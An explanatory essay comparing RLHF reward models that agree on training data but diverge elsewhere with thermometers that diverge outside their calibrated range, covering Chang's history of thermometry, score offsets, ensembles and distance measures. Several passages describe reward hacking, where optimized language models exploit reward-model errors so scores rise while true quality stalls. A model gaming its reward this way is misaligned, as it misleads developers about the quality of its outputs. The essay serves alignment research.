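# Reward models that disagree outside their training data, compared with thermometers that diverge outside their calibrated range

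## Why proxies that agree where they were checked come apart elsewhere

A thermometer does not display temperature directly. It displays the height of a column of liquid, and the marks on the glass turn that height into a number. Suppose that an instrument maker fills one tube with mercury, another with alcohol and another with water, stands them all in melting ice, and writes 0 at the level each column reaches. The maker then moves the tubes to boiling water, writes 100 at the new levels, and divides the distance between the two marks on each tube into a hundred equal parts. Melting ice and boiling water serve here as fixed points, that is, reproducible events to which makers assign a set temperature. The thermometers now agree at 0 and at 100, and hardly anywhere else. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, gives their readings in the book *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and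 NYU's lecture notes on *Inventing Temperature* reproduce them (all figures in °C):

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each row gives the thermometers' readings at the same temperature. When the mercury thermometer reads 25, the alcohol thermometer reads 22 and the water thermometer reads only 5. When the mercury reads 50, the water thermometer reads 24 degrees lower, but at 100 the two agree again. The thermometers agree in ice and in boiling water because the maker set their scales to match at those two points. Any liquid that stands higher in boiling water than in ice would have passed the same check, so passing it is no evidence that the thermometers agree between those points, below freezing or above boiling.

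Like thermometers outside their calibrated range, reward models can diverge on unfamiliar responses even when they score familiar ones alike. A reward model is a neural network that developers train on human judgements to give each response a score that stands in for its quality. The mercury column and the reward model are both proxies, measurable stand-ins for a quantity that someone cares about but cannot measure directly. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, have used Chang's history of thermometry to ask how far a concept measured in one setting carries over to another.

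### The problem of nomic measurement

Chang describes an obstacle to finding out which liquid is right, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "having to do with laws"). Experimenters want to know a quantity X, here temperature, but cannot observe it directly, so they infer it from a quantity they can observe, Y, here the height of a column. The inference requires a law, X = f(Y). The maker who ruled equal divisions on the glass assumed a law in which equal rises of the column mean equal rises of temperature. Testing that law requires comparing values of Y with values of X, but nobody has the values of X until some thermometer is known to be good.

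The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls the circle the problem of coordination, and adds that appealing to theory does not break it. A theory that mentions temperature has no definite application to particular things until someone chooses a way to measure temperature. Today's answer relies on the theory of ideal gases, whose behaviour has a simple linear relation to absolute temperature. But Granados Mateo (2026) points out in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that knowing a gas behaves ideally already seems to require a trustworthy thermometer.

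People did try to test f. In 1772 the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc published experiments in which water of known temperatures, mixed in known proportions, was to supply the missing values of X. De Luc's scale put boiling water at 80, so equal parts of boiling and ice-cold water ought to come out at 40. In a mixture that ought to have stood at 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2. Mercury won easily. The calculation, however, assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat anywhere on the scale. John Dalton, the English chemist, rejected the assumption in 1808 and argued that the true temperatures of the mixtures lay above De Luc's figures. René-Just Haüy, who worked from a rival theory of heat, had argued in 1803 that they lay below. De Luc had tested one assumed law with the help of another,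 and the critics were free to dispute the second. (In the 1840s the French experimentalist Henri Victor Regnault asked for less, only that thermometers of one type agree among themselves.)

### What a reward model is, and what optimization does to it

There is a comparable gap in judging a language model's answers, because nobody can write a formula for how good an answer is. The usual workaround is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores from the reward model.

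The preferences come as pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater chose over the other. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer, which takes the network's internal state at the end of a response and turns it into a single number, r. A formula from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these numbers to the raters' choices:

P(rater prefers B to A) = σ(r(B) − r(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

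Two responses with equal scores each have a probability of one half of being chosen. A response that scores 1 higher than the other has a probability of about 0.73, and one that scores 3 higher has about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If a reward model added 10 to its score for every response to a given prompt, its predicted choices would not change, so a score of 4 means nothing on its own. For this reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, calls a reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device". In this respect, a reward model's raw output is further from a measurement than the height of a mercury column, which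 is at least marked at 0 and 100.

Once trained, a reward model can steer a language model in two main ways, both of which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, use in their experiments. The simpler is best-of-n: draw n responses to a prompt, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The language model itself stays as it was. Reinforcement learning does change it. Developers look for the version of the language model that maximizes

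average reward − λ × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes it. The smaller λ is, the further the language model moves from its starting point and the more reward it gains.

Either procedure moves the reward model off-distribution, onto cases unlike the data its developers trained and checked it on. For best-of-n, the divergence from the original language model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 0.2 for n = 2 and about 3.2 for n = 64, so selecting from more samples allows a larger departure. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes the general problem. The reward model is trained on one distribution of prompts and responses, but the optimized language model produces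 another, which may contain outputs that were rare or absent in the first. Good predictions on the first distribution therefore don't guarantee good predictions on the second.

The shift also favours responses with high scores. A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model has overrated it, and a search for high scores collects both kinds. If the search goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is called overoptimization or reward hacking. Keeping λ large limits the damage but, as Eisenstein and colleagues observe, does not correct the reward model's errors. Developers also want the model to move away from the original where doing so truly improves it.

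### Many functions, one set of labels

That a reward model makes mistakes off-distribution is hardly surprising. It is less obvious why reward models with the same training data should make different ones. The explanation is underspecification, the condition in which many models fit the training data equally well and behave differently elsewhere. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, make the idea precise with a set:

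F^ε = { f in F : L_p(f) ≤ ε }

Here F is the collection of functions the learner may choose from, p is the distribution that supplies the training examples, L_p(f) is the average error of f on examples from p, and ε is a small bound. The set contains every function that does well on cases drawn from p, including cases it has never seen. Developers normally check a model on examples held back from training, but those examples also come from p, so the check cannot distinguish between members of the set.

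Lee and colleagues illustrate the definition with photographs in which every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. A classifier that relies on the animal and one that relies on the ground both label every photograph correctly. They differ only when the animal and the ground don't match, as with a cow in a desert. A similar problem occurs with chest X-rays. Many of the images that show a collapsed lung also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it, and a standard classifier can learn to detect the drain. It then does worse on patients who haven't been treated yet, for whom it would be most useful.

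A thermometer calibrated at only two points is badly underspecified, because every curve through those points has zero error on the "training data". Mercury, alcohol and water follow three such curves.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of training text. They then turned each model into a reward model five times, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time. This happened at every size, both in summarizing posts and in acting as a helpful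 assistant.

Taken alone, that figure somewhat overstates the problem. Several of the 16 responses may be about equally good, so two sensible judges could choose differently without either being wrong. The scores are stronger evidence of disagreement. Reward models from other pretraining runs rated a given model's top-scoring responses significantly lower than models from its own run did, and the gap also appeared in the larger networks.

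The experiment also shows that ε need not be small. On the summarization and assistant tasks, the reward models predicted the raters' choices only 66 to 71 percent of the time on average. A larger ε admits more functions to the set, so the labels constrain the reward model even less than "fitting the data equally well" might suggest.

### A correspondence to be tested

A thermometer's fixed points correspond to a reward model's labelled data. The thermometric substance, the liquid or gas whose expansion moves the reading, corresponds to pretraining, the phase in which a network learns from general text before it sees any preferences. The range of temperatures corresponds to the distribution of prompts and responses. This comparison still needs to be tested, and each of the three correspondences is somewhat imperfect.

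Neither fixed points nor labels come ready-made. According to NYU's notes on the first chapter of *Inventing Temperature*, proposed fixed points included the melting of butter, the temperature of the deep cellars of the Paris Observatory and, in Isaac Newton's case, the heat of blood. Even the boiling point of water was hard to establish. Granados Mateo recounts that when the Royal Society set up a committee on the matter in 1776, the best thermometers of the day gave boiling points that differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the air, and the water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled explosively. The boiling point became dependable once experimenters had specified the pressure and hung the thermometer in the steam instead of the water.

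Preference labels also depend on how people collect them. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that pairs of very similar responses can give noisy labels. Unlike a finished thermometer, which matches its fixed points exactly, a well-trained reward model still contradicts a good share of its labels.

The substance in a thermometer seems to be a better match for a reward model's pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) discusses two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's language model Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama model to variants of "Freedom". To rule out differences in training procedure as the cause, the researchers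 trained reward models from both bases with identical data and settings. The gap between the Gemma and Llama models was widest at the start of training, narrowed, and then stopped closing about a third of the way through.

With roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more, the difference between reward models built on Gemma and Llama shrank considerably, much as calibrating at more points would bring an alcohol thermometer's readings closer to a mercury one's. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. These tests used one-word answers and covered mainly two dimensions of value, so they show that the base model matters, but not how much it matters for a long response to an everyday request.

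The reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues disagreed outside their training data even though they had the same architecture and the same source of pretraining text. That is closer to two mercury thermometers disagreeing than to a mercury thermometer disagreeing with an alcohol one. What should count as "the same substance" for a neural network is therefore an open question, and the answer affects which of the thermometer tests apply.

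The comparison is probably weakest where it treats a reward model's training distribution like a thermometer's calibrated range. Temperatures lie on a line, so it is clear whether a reading falls between the fixed points or beyond them. Prompts and responses have no such order, and a developer may not know that a new case is far from the old ones. Reward models, unlike thermometers, are also used to select what they measure. Best-of-n sampling generates many responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, which is roughly like searching through thousands of baths for the one that makes a particular thermometer read highest.

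A developer who distrusts a reward model's score can often pay people to judge the response, and so test f on cases where it has not been checked. De Luc could not do the same for thermometers without a further assumption. The developer's test works only as long as the raters can tell a good response from a bad one.

Three families of methods try to use the disagreement between proxies. One is the ensemble, a set of models trained for the same task. Developers compare or combine the models' scores, often lowering a response's score when the models disagree about it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) explains that a response can then no longer succeed by exploiting a single model, but that an error common to all the models produces no disagreement.

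Diversify-and-disambiguate methods, named after work by Lee and colleagues, train several predictors to fit the same labelled data but differ on new, unlabelled cases. A little more information, such as the correct label for one cow in a desert, is then enough to choose which predictor to keep.

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept or a goal to situations in which its original definition breaks down. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, gives the example of death. People once defined death as the stopping of the heart, but had to redefine it as the death of the brain when surgeons learned to stop a patient's heart and have the patient walking the next day.

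## Putting readings on one scale and testing instruments of the same kind

Ensembles, diversify-and-disambiguate methods and concept extrapolation all start from a difference between proxies. Before developers can use that difference, they need to know that it isn't just the result of the proxies having different scales. Thermometer makers rule this out by using two fixed points to give all thermometers the same zero and unit. So when a mercury thermometer reads 50 and an alcohol thermometer reads 44, the gap reflects how the two liquids expand.

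Preference data give a reward model no such zero, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two responses to the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues write the consequence as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, and C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt alone. The reward models r and r′ fit every set of preferences equally well.

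Suppose reward model A scores three responses to one prompt 2, 1 and 0, while reward model B scores them 7, 6 and 5. The scores differ by 5 on every response, but both sets imply a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers the first response to the second, and 0.88 that a rater prefers the first to the third. Preferences between these responses therefore can't favour A over B, and best-of-n would choose the same response with either model. The offset can also change with the prompt, so B might score 3 lower than A on the next question. A thermometer with this fault would have a zero that moved whenever someone carried it into another room, so its readings could be compared only within a room.

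The offset does damage once developers combine scores. Take a third reward model, D, which scores the same responses 5, 6 and 7 and so reverses A's ranking. A cautious developer might use the lower of A's and D's scores, or might treat their standard deviation as a measure of disagreement. Both calculations come out differently once the developer has subtracted each model's average score for the prompt:

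| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| D, raw | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Minimum, raw | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Standard deviation, raw | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| A, centred | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| D, centred | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minimum, centred | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Standard deviation, centred | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The minimum of the raw scores repeats A's scores, so D has no influence on the choice. The raw standard deviation suggests that the models disagree most about the third response and least about the first. Once the offsets are removed, A and D disagree equally about the first and third responses and agree on the second, which now has the highest minimum score. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues call the minimum and the median meaningless for reward models with different offsets. The mean is safer because adding a constant to all of one model's scores raises every response's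 mean by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged.

The unit is slightly better defined than the zero. A difference of 1 always corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 that a rater picks the higher-scoring response. But those odds describe how consistently raters choose that response, not how much better it is. If raters often disagree about subtle errors, the fitted gap between a correct answer and a subtly wrong one will be small, however much the error matters. Where raters always agree, a wider gap always fits a little better, so the gap's width depends partly on how long the model is trained. Two reward models can therefore have units of different sizes.

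### Fixing the zero and the unit

One remedy is to choose the zero during training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to the usual loss, so that training minimizes the average of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + η × (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

with η set to 0.01 for the preference data. The first term is blind to C(x). The second is smallest when the two scores add up to zero. If a reward model gives a pair of responses 7 and 6, the squared sum is 169. Shifting the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 brings it down to 0 without changing the predicted choice at all, so training favours the shift.

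The midpoint of a training pair now serves as a fixed point, as melting ice does for thermometers, but it works less well. Melting ice has the same temperature in every workshop, whereas a pair of excellent responses and a pair of poor ones both have their midpoint at zero. The penalty makes the reward models in an ensemble agree on a convention, but it does not make a score of 1 represent the same quality on different prompts. It also applies only to training prompts, so on a new prompt the zero depends on how each network generalizes.

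Some reward models avoid the problem because they learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source. These labels determine the level of the scores as well as the differences between them. Eisenstein and colleagues note that developers can combine these models without adjusting the scores.

A second remedy works on finished reward models. Afrin and Shihab convert each model's raw score s to

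r = (s − μ) / τ

where μ and τ are an offset and a unit that developers estimate for that model on held-out data. They keep these data apart from training, from the search for high-scoring responses and from the final evaluation. Each model gets two numbers, just as each thermometer gets two marks. But a single μ removes only an offset that a model adds everywhere, and C(x) can differ from prompt to prompt. Afrin and Shihab's formula for the expected disagreement on a prompt, which they measure as the variance of the models' scores around their mean, accordingly has two parts:

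expected disagreement = spread of the models' offsets for this prompt + spread of their errors on particular responses

Only errors on particular responses can change which response scores highest, and a large total might consist entirely of offsets. A developer can remove the offsets by comparing score differences between responses to the same prompt or, as in the table above, by subtracting each model's average for the prompt.

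Differences between prompts can also create false agreement. Afrin and Shihab describe a 2026 audit by Landesberg that used 5,000 prompts with four candidate responses each. The overall correlation between an automated judge's scores and the labels badly overstated how well the judge chose among the four responses. Most of the correlation arose because some prompts had higher scores and labels than others, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

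A single unit for each model may also be too crude. *InfAlign* (2024) used a reward model trained on preferences for helpful answers to score 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, then plotted each score against its rank among the 100. By the paper's definition of perfect calibration, the points for every prompt would lie on the same diagonal line. For most prompts they lay well away from it, by distances that varied with the prompt. The same increase in score could therefore move a response up many ranks on one prompt and few on another.

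Replacing scores with ranks would put them on a common scale but discard the sizes of the gaps between them. Afrin and Shihab warn that a rank transformation does not by itself justify adding or averaging scores from different models. Where raw scores have no consistent unit, they suggest isotonic calibration, which uses held-out data to fit an increasing curve from each model's score to a common target. The target has to come from outside the models, just as the ice and steam used to calibrate thermometers were independent of the thermometers.

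### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Researchers have also built measures of how far apart two whole reward functions are. EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, comes from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020). It applies to any agent that moves from state to state and earns a reward at each step. In that setting a designer can add

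γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the factor by which later rewards count for less. This change is called potential shaping. Whatever the agent gains on entering a state, it gives back on leaving. Its total changes by an amount that depends only on where it started, so the best course of action stays the same.

EPIC first puts both reward functions into a standard form in which any shaping cancels, then calculates the Pearson correlation ρ between them over a chosen distribution of steps. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Correlation ignores added constants and positive multipliers, so the distance is 0 for two functions that differ only in shaping, offset or scale, and 1 for exact opposites.

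In a one-turn exchange, the prompt is the starting state and nothing follows the response, so shaping only subtracts Φ(x) from every score, an offset equivalent to C(x). On the three responses above, the EPIC distance is 0 between A and B and 1 between A and D. But EPIC depends on the chosen distribution, so a small distance on familiar prompts and responses is not evidence of a small distance off-distribution.

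STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), which Skalse, Farnik and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a family of distances with a similar construction. Each one cancels shaping, divides by the overall size of what is left, and measures the remaining difference. STARC distances also ignore how reward is divided among the states that might follow an action, provided the action's expected reward stays the same. This matters for a robot on slippery ground but not for a one-turn answer, where the response fully determines the outcome. STARC adds a guarantee that the distance sets both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, the most reward an agent could lose by optimizing one reward function when the other is the true one.

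Whether a difference is harmless depends on what developers do with the scores:

| Change to the scores | Predicted rater choices | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning at fixed λ | EPIC and STARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add C(x) | Same | Same | Same | 0 |
| Double every score | Different | Same | Different | 0 |
| Stretch high scores more than low ones | Different | Same | Different | Above 0 |

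Doubling every score has the same effect on reinforcement learning as halving λ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model. Two reward models at an EPIC distance of zero can therefore train a language model to behave quite differently. Developers have to set the unit of the scores for reinforcement learning but can ignore it for best-of-n.

### Regnault's test

A common scale lets people compare readings, but it does not show which instrument to trust. De Luc tried to find out, but his attempt relied on a disputed theory of heat. Regnault avoided the dispute by requiring comparability. If thermometers of one type give different readings in the same circumstances, that type cannot be a reliable guide to temperature, whatever heat turns out to be.

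Regnault first varied the glass of mercury thermometers. A glass bulb expands along with the mercury inside it, so the height of the column depends on both expansions. NYU's notes reproduce Chang's table of the results, published in 1847. The table below leaves out a fourth kind of glass, whose readings fell between the others (all figures in °C):

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Mercury in green glass | Largest gap between mercury thermometers |
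|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 150.30 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 201.25 | 199.70 | 200.80 | 1.55 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 251.85 | 2.95 |
| 300 | 305.72 | 301.08 | – | 4.64 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | – | 6.50 |

The last column compares the mercury thermometers directly, so it does not depend on the air thermometer being right. At the hottest setting, mercury in crystal and mercury in ordinary glass differed by 6.50 degrees. *Standard Scale of Temperatures*, a chapter from an early twentieth-century textbook on measuring high temperatures, puts the largest difference between the fixed points at 0.30 degrees, so someone who tested the thermometers only between ice and steam would have had little reason to worry.

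An air thermometer of the kind Regnault tested holds a fixed volume of air in a bulb and measures its pressure p. Pressures in melting ice and in steam supply the two marks, and the temperature follows from

t = 100 × (p − p₀) / (p₁₀₀ − p₀)

This test varied the density of the air. At 0 °C, the air in one thermometer had a pressure of 763 millimetres of mercury, and the thinner air in another had a pressure of 583. NYU's table gives their readings at six temperatures above the freezing point. When one read 212.25, the other read 212.27, and the largest difference was 0.29 degrees, near 340 °C. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* reports a second comparison, in which one thermometer held air at about twice the pressure of the other and their readings stayed within 0.13 degrees of each other up to 324 °C.

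Mercury thermometers had failed the test and air thermometers had passed, but Regnault had used mercury thermometers to build the air thermometer. Some of the air sat in thin tubes outside the heated bulb, and Regnault used mercury to measure its temperature, which affected the calculation. NYU's notes give Chang's reasons for allowing this. The tubes held little air, so an error in its temperature had little effect on the result. They were also fairly cool, and mercury and air thermometers agree well between 0 and 100 °C and somewhat above.

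A rough calculation shows that the mercury had little effect. If the tubes hold one hundredth as much air as the bulb, an error of one degree in the tubes' temperature shifts a reading near 330 °C by about two hundredths of a degree.

Chang's last and more general reason is that Regnault checked the final readings against one another, so he did not have to justify each step that produced them. If the mercury thermometers had introduced a serious error that varied between instruments, the air thermometers would have disagreed. The penalty that fixes a reward model's zero can be justified in a similar way. Developers don't have to believe that every pair of responses has the same average quality, as long as the penalty makes scores comparable and they then check how well the resulting scores agree.

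### What passing the test leaves open

Comparability requires only one assumption about temperature, that a body has no more than one temperature at a time, which Chang calls the principle of single value. De Luc's experiment had needed two assumptions, the disputed one about warming water and another that mixing conserves heat. When a prediction rests on several assumptions, a wrong result does not show which one to give up. Chang calls Regnault's approach "minimalist overdetermination", which means determining one quantity several times, with as few assumptions as possible, and checking whether the answers match.

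Because the test relies on so few assumptions, a failure is hard to dismiss. If two mercury thermometers read 360.50 and 354.00 in the same bath, at least one is wrong, and "mercury thermometer" is not a specific enough description for accurate work.

Passing this test supports a much weaker conclusion than failing it. If the pressure of air rose along a slight curve as it warmed, and the curve had the same shape at every density, all air thermometers would agree on the same wrong temperature, such as 50 when the true temperature was 48. Regnault did not rule this out. According to NYU's notes on a later part of Chang's book, he never established that air expands linearly, and his tests reached only about 340 °C. Theoretical support came later. According to *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, experiments by James Joule and William Thomson established that Regnault's air thermometers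 agree in practice with the thermodynamic scale, which defines temperature without relying on any particular substance.

Passing the test also shows agreement only across the parameters the experimenter varied. Granados Mateo observes that one could always think of another parameter to change, so Regnault had to judge when the agreement was good enough to rely on. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* gives his comparisons of air thermometers with hydrogen and carbon dioxide ones. Their readings stayed within about 0.2 degrees of each other up to about 325 °C. Regnault estimated his experimental error at about the same size and concluded that one gas would serve as well as another.

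Unlike the other gases, one that was almost certainly sulphur dioxide gave readings that diverged from those of an air thermometer. The gap grew steadily from 0.46 degrees at about 137 °C to 2.95 degrees when the air thermometer read 320.68 and the other read 317.73. NYU's notes call the gas sulfuric acid, but that is a liquid at room temperature. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* lists "sulphurous acid", an old name for sulphur dioxide, as the gas in Regnault's experiments whose expansion varied markedly with temperature.

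### Twenty-five reward models of one kind

To run Regnault's test on reward models, a developer needs several models trained with the same recipe, a feature to vary between them, and responses on which to compare their scores. A 2023 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues comes close to this design. They trained reward models with the T5 architecture and 220 million, 770 million or 3 billion parameters. For each task and size, they trained 25 models, five from each of five pretraining runs.

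The design contains two comparability tests, one inside the other. Two reward models from the same pretraining run differ only in the fine-tuning seed, like two thermometers with bulbs from one batch of glass. Two from different runs share a recipe but little else. For the summarization task, with 64 candidate summaries of each post, the results were:

| Parameters | Accuracy on held-out preferences | Same top summary, same pretraining run | Same top summary, different runs |
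|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 43% | 26% |

Two reward models choosing at random would agree 1.6 percent of the time, so even models from different runs have a good deal in common. The larger networks were more accurate, but between the two larger sizes, agreement across runs barely changed and agreement within a run fell. On the assistant task with 32 candidates, agreement within runs also fell as the networks grew, from 55 to 47 percent, while agreement across runs rose slightly, from 32 to about 35 percent. The fine-tuning seed seems to matter more in larger networks, at least among these.

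Choosing the best of 64 summaries yields a smaller gain when other reward models score the result. In the largest summarization models, a summary drawn at random scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 scored 2.88 on the reward model used to choose it, 2.63 on others from the same pretraining run, and 2.35 on those from other runs. Subtracting the random summary's score gives the gain and removes any offset C(x). Compared with the gain on the reward model used to choose the summary, the gain was 89 percent as large on models from the same run and 76 percent as large on those from other runs.

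Those shares hardly depend on n. With only two candidates they were 90 and 76 percent. The unconfirmed part grew from 0.15 to 0.53 points because the whole gain grew. The shares probably change so little because best-of-n always draws from the same language model. A larger n reaches further into the upper tail of that model's responses but does not change the kind of response it produces.

Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries of each validation post after every 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning and had pairs of reward models rank them. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the scores, so offsets and units don't affect it. In the earlier example, it is 1 for A and B and −1 for A and D. The average correlation fell as training went on. It fell most when λ was small and the language model could move furthest from its starting point,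 and it was substantially lower between reward models from different pretraining runs. Regnault saw something similar with mercury thermometers, whose readings spread apart as the bath's temperature moved away from the calibrated range.

A language model under strong optimization may produce five summaries that are nearly alike, and reward models could then rank them differently without disagreeing about anything important. Regnault did not face this complication, and rank correlation cannot distinguish it from a real difference over quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls the fault oversensitivity. Reward models can separate good responses from bad ones but still assign different scores to equally good responses. A thermometer with the same fault would show hundredths of a degree when only whole degrees were meaningful. Some of the disagreement over the best of 64 summaries must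 come from oversensitivity.

That makes the low agreement less alarming for a developer who only wants an acceptable summary, but not much less so for one who optimizes hard. *Discretizing Reward Models* argues that a language model can learn to exploit oversensitivity, so it is more than noise that averages out. The unconfirmed quarter of the gain also remains a problem even among summaries of equal quality, because a reward model that gives a higher score when quality has not improved is wrong.

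### Newer and larger reward models

These outdated figures come from 2023 and from networks of at most 3 billion parameters, which matched at most about 71 percent of raters' choices. *Discretizing Reward Models* reports that by 2026 the best reward models agreed with 94 percent of the annotated preferences on RewardBench, a standard test set, and with 84 percent on its harder successor. These benchmarks differ from the 2023 tasks, so the percentages can't be compared directly, but reward models that fit their labels better might also give more comparable scores.

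In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on one preference dataset with identical settings, all starting from the same 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The ten models gave widely different scores to the same correct answer about who created Superman.

That example alone proves little, because ten different values of C(x) would produce the same picture. In the paper's appendix, Banerjee and colleagues also report differences that constant offsets cannot explain. They attribute these to the small size of preference datasets compared with the text used in pretraining, and to the randomness of a short training run. Since all ten models share one pretrained network, this is only the inner of the two comparability tests. The outer test requires pretraining several networks, which would be extremely expensive at the size of a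 current language model.

*Reward Auditor* (2025) covers larger models but addresses a different question. It tested whether 26 finished reward models kept their ability to judge when prompts or responses were altered, for instance in style. Twenty-one failed to do so on both kinds of alteration. Changes to the style of responses did more harm than changes to prompts.

The 26 audited models included three sizes of one family, InternLM2. The audit found significant weaknesses on four of ten alterations for the model with 1.8 billion parameters, seven for the one with 7 billion and six for the one with 20 billion. All three sizes were weak on the same three alterations, but their other weaknesses varied. The audit compared each model with labels rather than with the other sizes, so it is indirect evidence about comparability. Still, it gives no sign that greater size alone makes models of one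 family behave alike.

### Two outcomes that Regnault escaped

Comparability tests do not always single out one type of instrument. NYU's notes describe two ways Regnault's test could have failed to do so. Several types of thermometer might have passed, each giving consistent readings within its type but different readings from the other types. Or every type might have failed because thermometers of the same type disagreed.

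Regnault did not have to choose between air, hydrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers, because the hydrogen and carbon dioxide readings matched those of air to within his experimental error. If sulphur dioxide thermometers had agreed with each other as closely as air thermometers did, comparability would have given no reason to prefer either gas, even though the two differed by almost 3 degrees near 320 °C.

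Finer measurements later showed a similar disagreement on a much smaller scale. *Standard Scale of Temperatures* reports that Pierre Chappuis, working at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, found systematic differences between hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers even between the fixed points. At 50 °C the nitrogen thermometer read 0.009 degrees above the hydrogen one and 0.059 degrees above the carbon dioxide one. The Bureau dealt with this by making one instrument the standard, a constant-volume hydrogen thermometer with a specified gas pressure at the melting point of ice.

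The reward-model results look more like the case in which no type of thermometer passes the test. The 25 models of Eisenstein and colleagues were as well matched on familiar data as mercury thermometers are below 100 °C. Sharing a training recipe, or even a pretraining run, was not enough to make them agree closely on the responses that optimization selects.

A developer could respond by defining the type of reward model more narrowly. Reward models from one pretraining run agree better than those from several, and two with identical seeds and data would agree perfectly because they would be copies of the same network. But this kind of agreement is weak evidence that the scores are accurate. Models from the same run gave higher scores to one another's choices, which Eisenstein and colleagues interpret as overestimates caused by the shared pretrained state. Regnault tested a broader type of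 thermometer by varying the density of the air and then the gas itself, and the readings still agreed after most of the changes. He could instead have accepted mercury thermometers on condition that all of them used one kind of glass, which would have been like restricting reward models to one pretraining run.

Reward models also differ by type. Christian and colleagues found that those built on Gemma and those built on Llama favoured different values even after identical training. But the ten reward models that Banerjee and colleagues trained from a single Gemma model did not agree closely with one another, so the difference between Gemma and Llama models is not a conflict between types that are each consistent.

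## Building proxies that rely on different features

Two reward models trained with different seeds can give different summaries the highest score out of 64, even though their scores depend on the same features. Similarly, mercury thermometers give different readings because of their glass, but they all depend on how mercury expands. Averaging the readings of a hundred mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass would remove much of the scatter due to the glass but none of the error due to the mercury. Finding that error requires a thermometer that uses something other than mercury.

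Most work on building neural networks that rely on different features concerns image classifiers, where researchers can control exactly which features predict the label.

### Why retrained networks rely on the same features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) studies how standard training tends to find the simplest rule that fits the labels. The paper counts a feature as simpler if the boundary that best separates the classes using that feature needs fewer straight pieces. For example, a single cut by colour separates white swans from all bears except polar bears. Shape would separate swans from polar bears too, but it needs a more complicated boundary.

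Each image in one of their datasets joins a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always comes with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label. After training, the researchers randomized one half at a time, which broke its connection with the label. Randomizing the photographs had essentially no effect on the networks' outputs, while randomizing the digits reduced accuracy to chance. Four architectures behaved this way, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4 percent accuracy.

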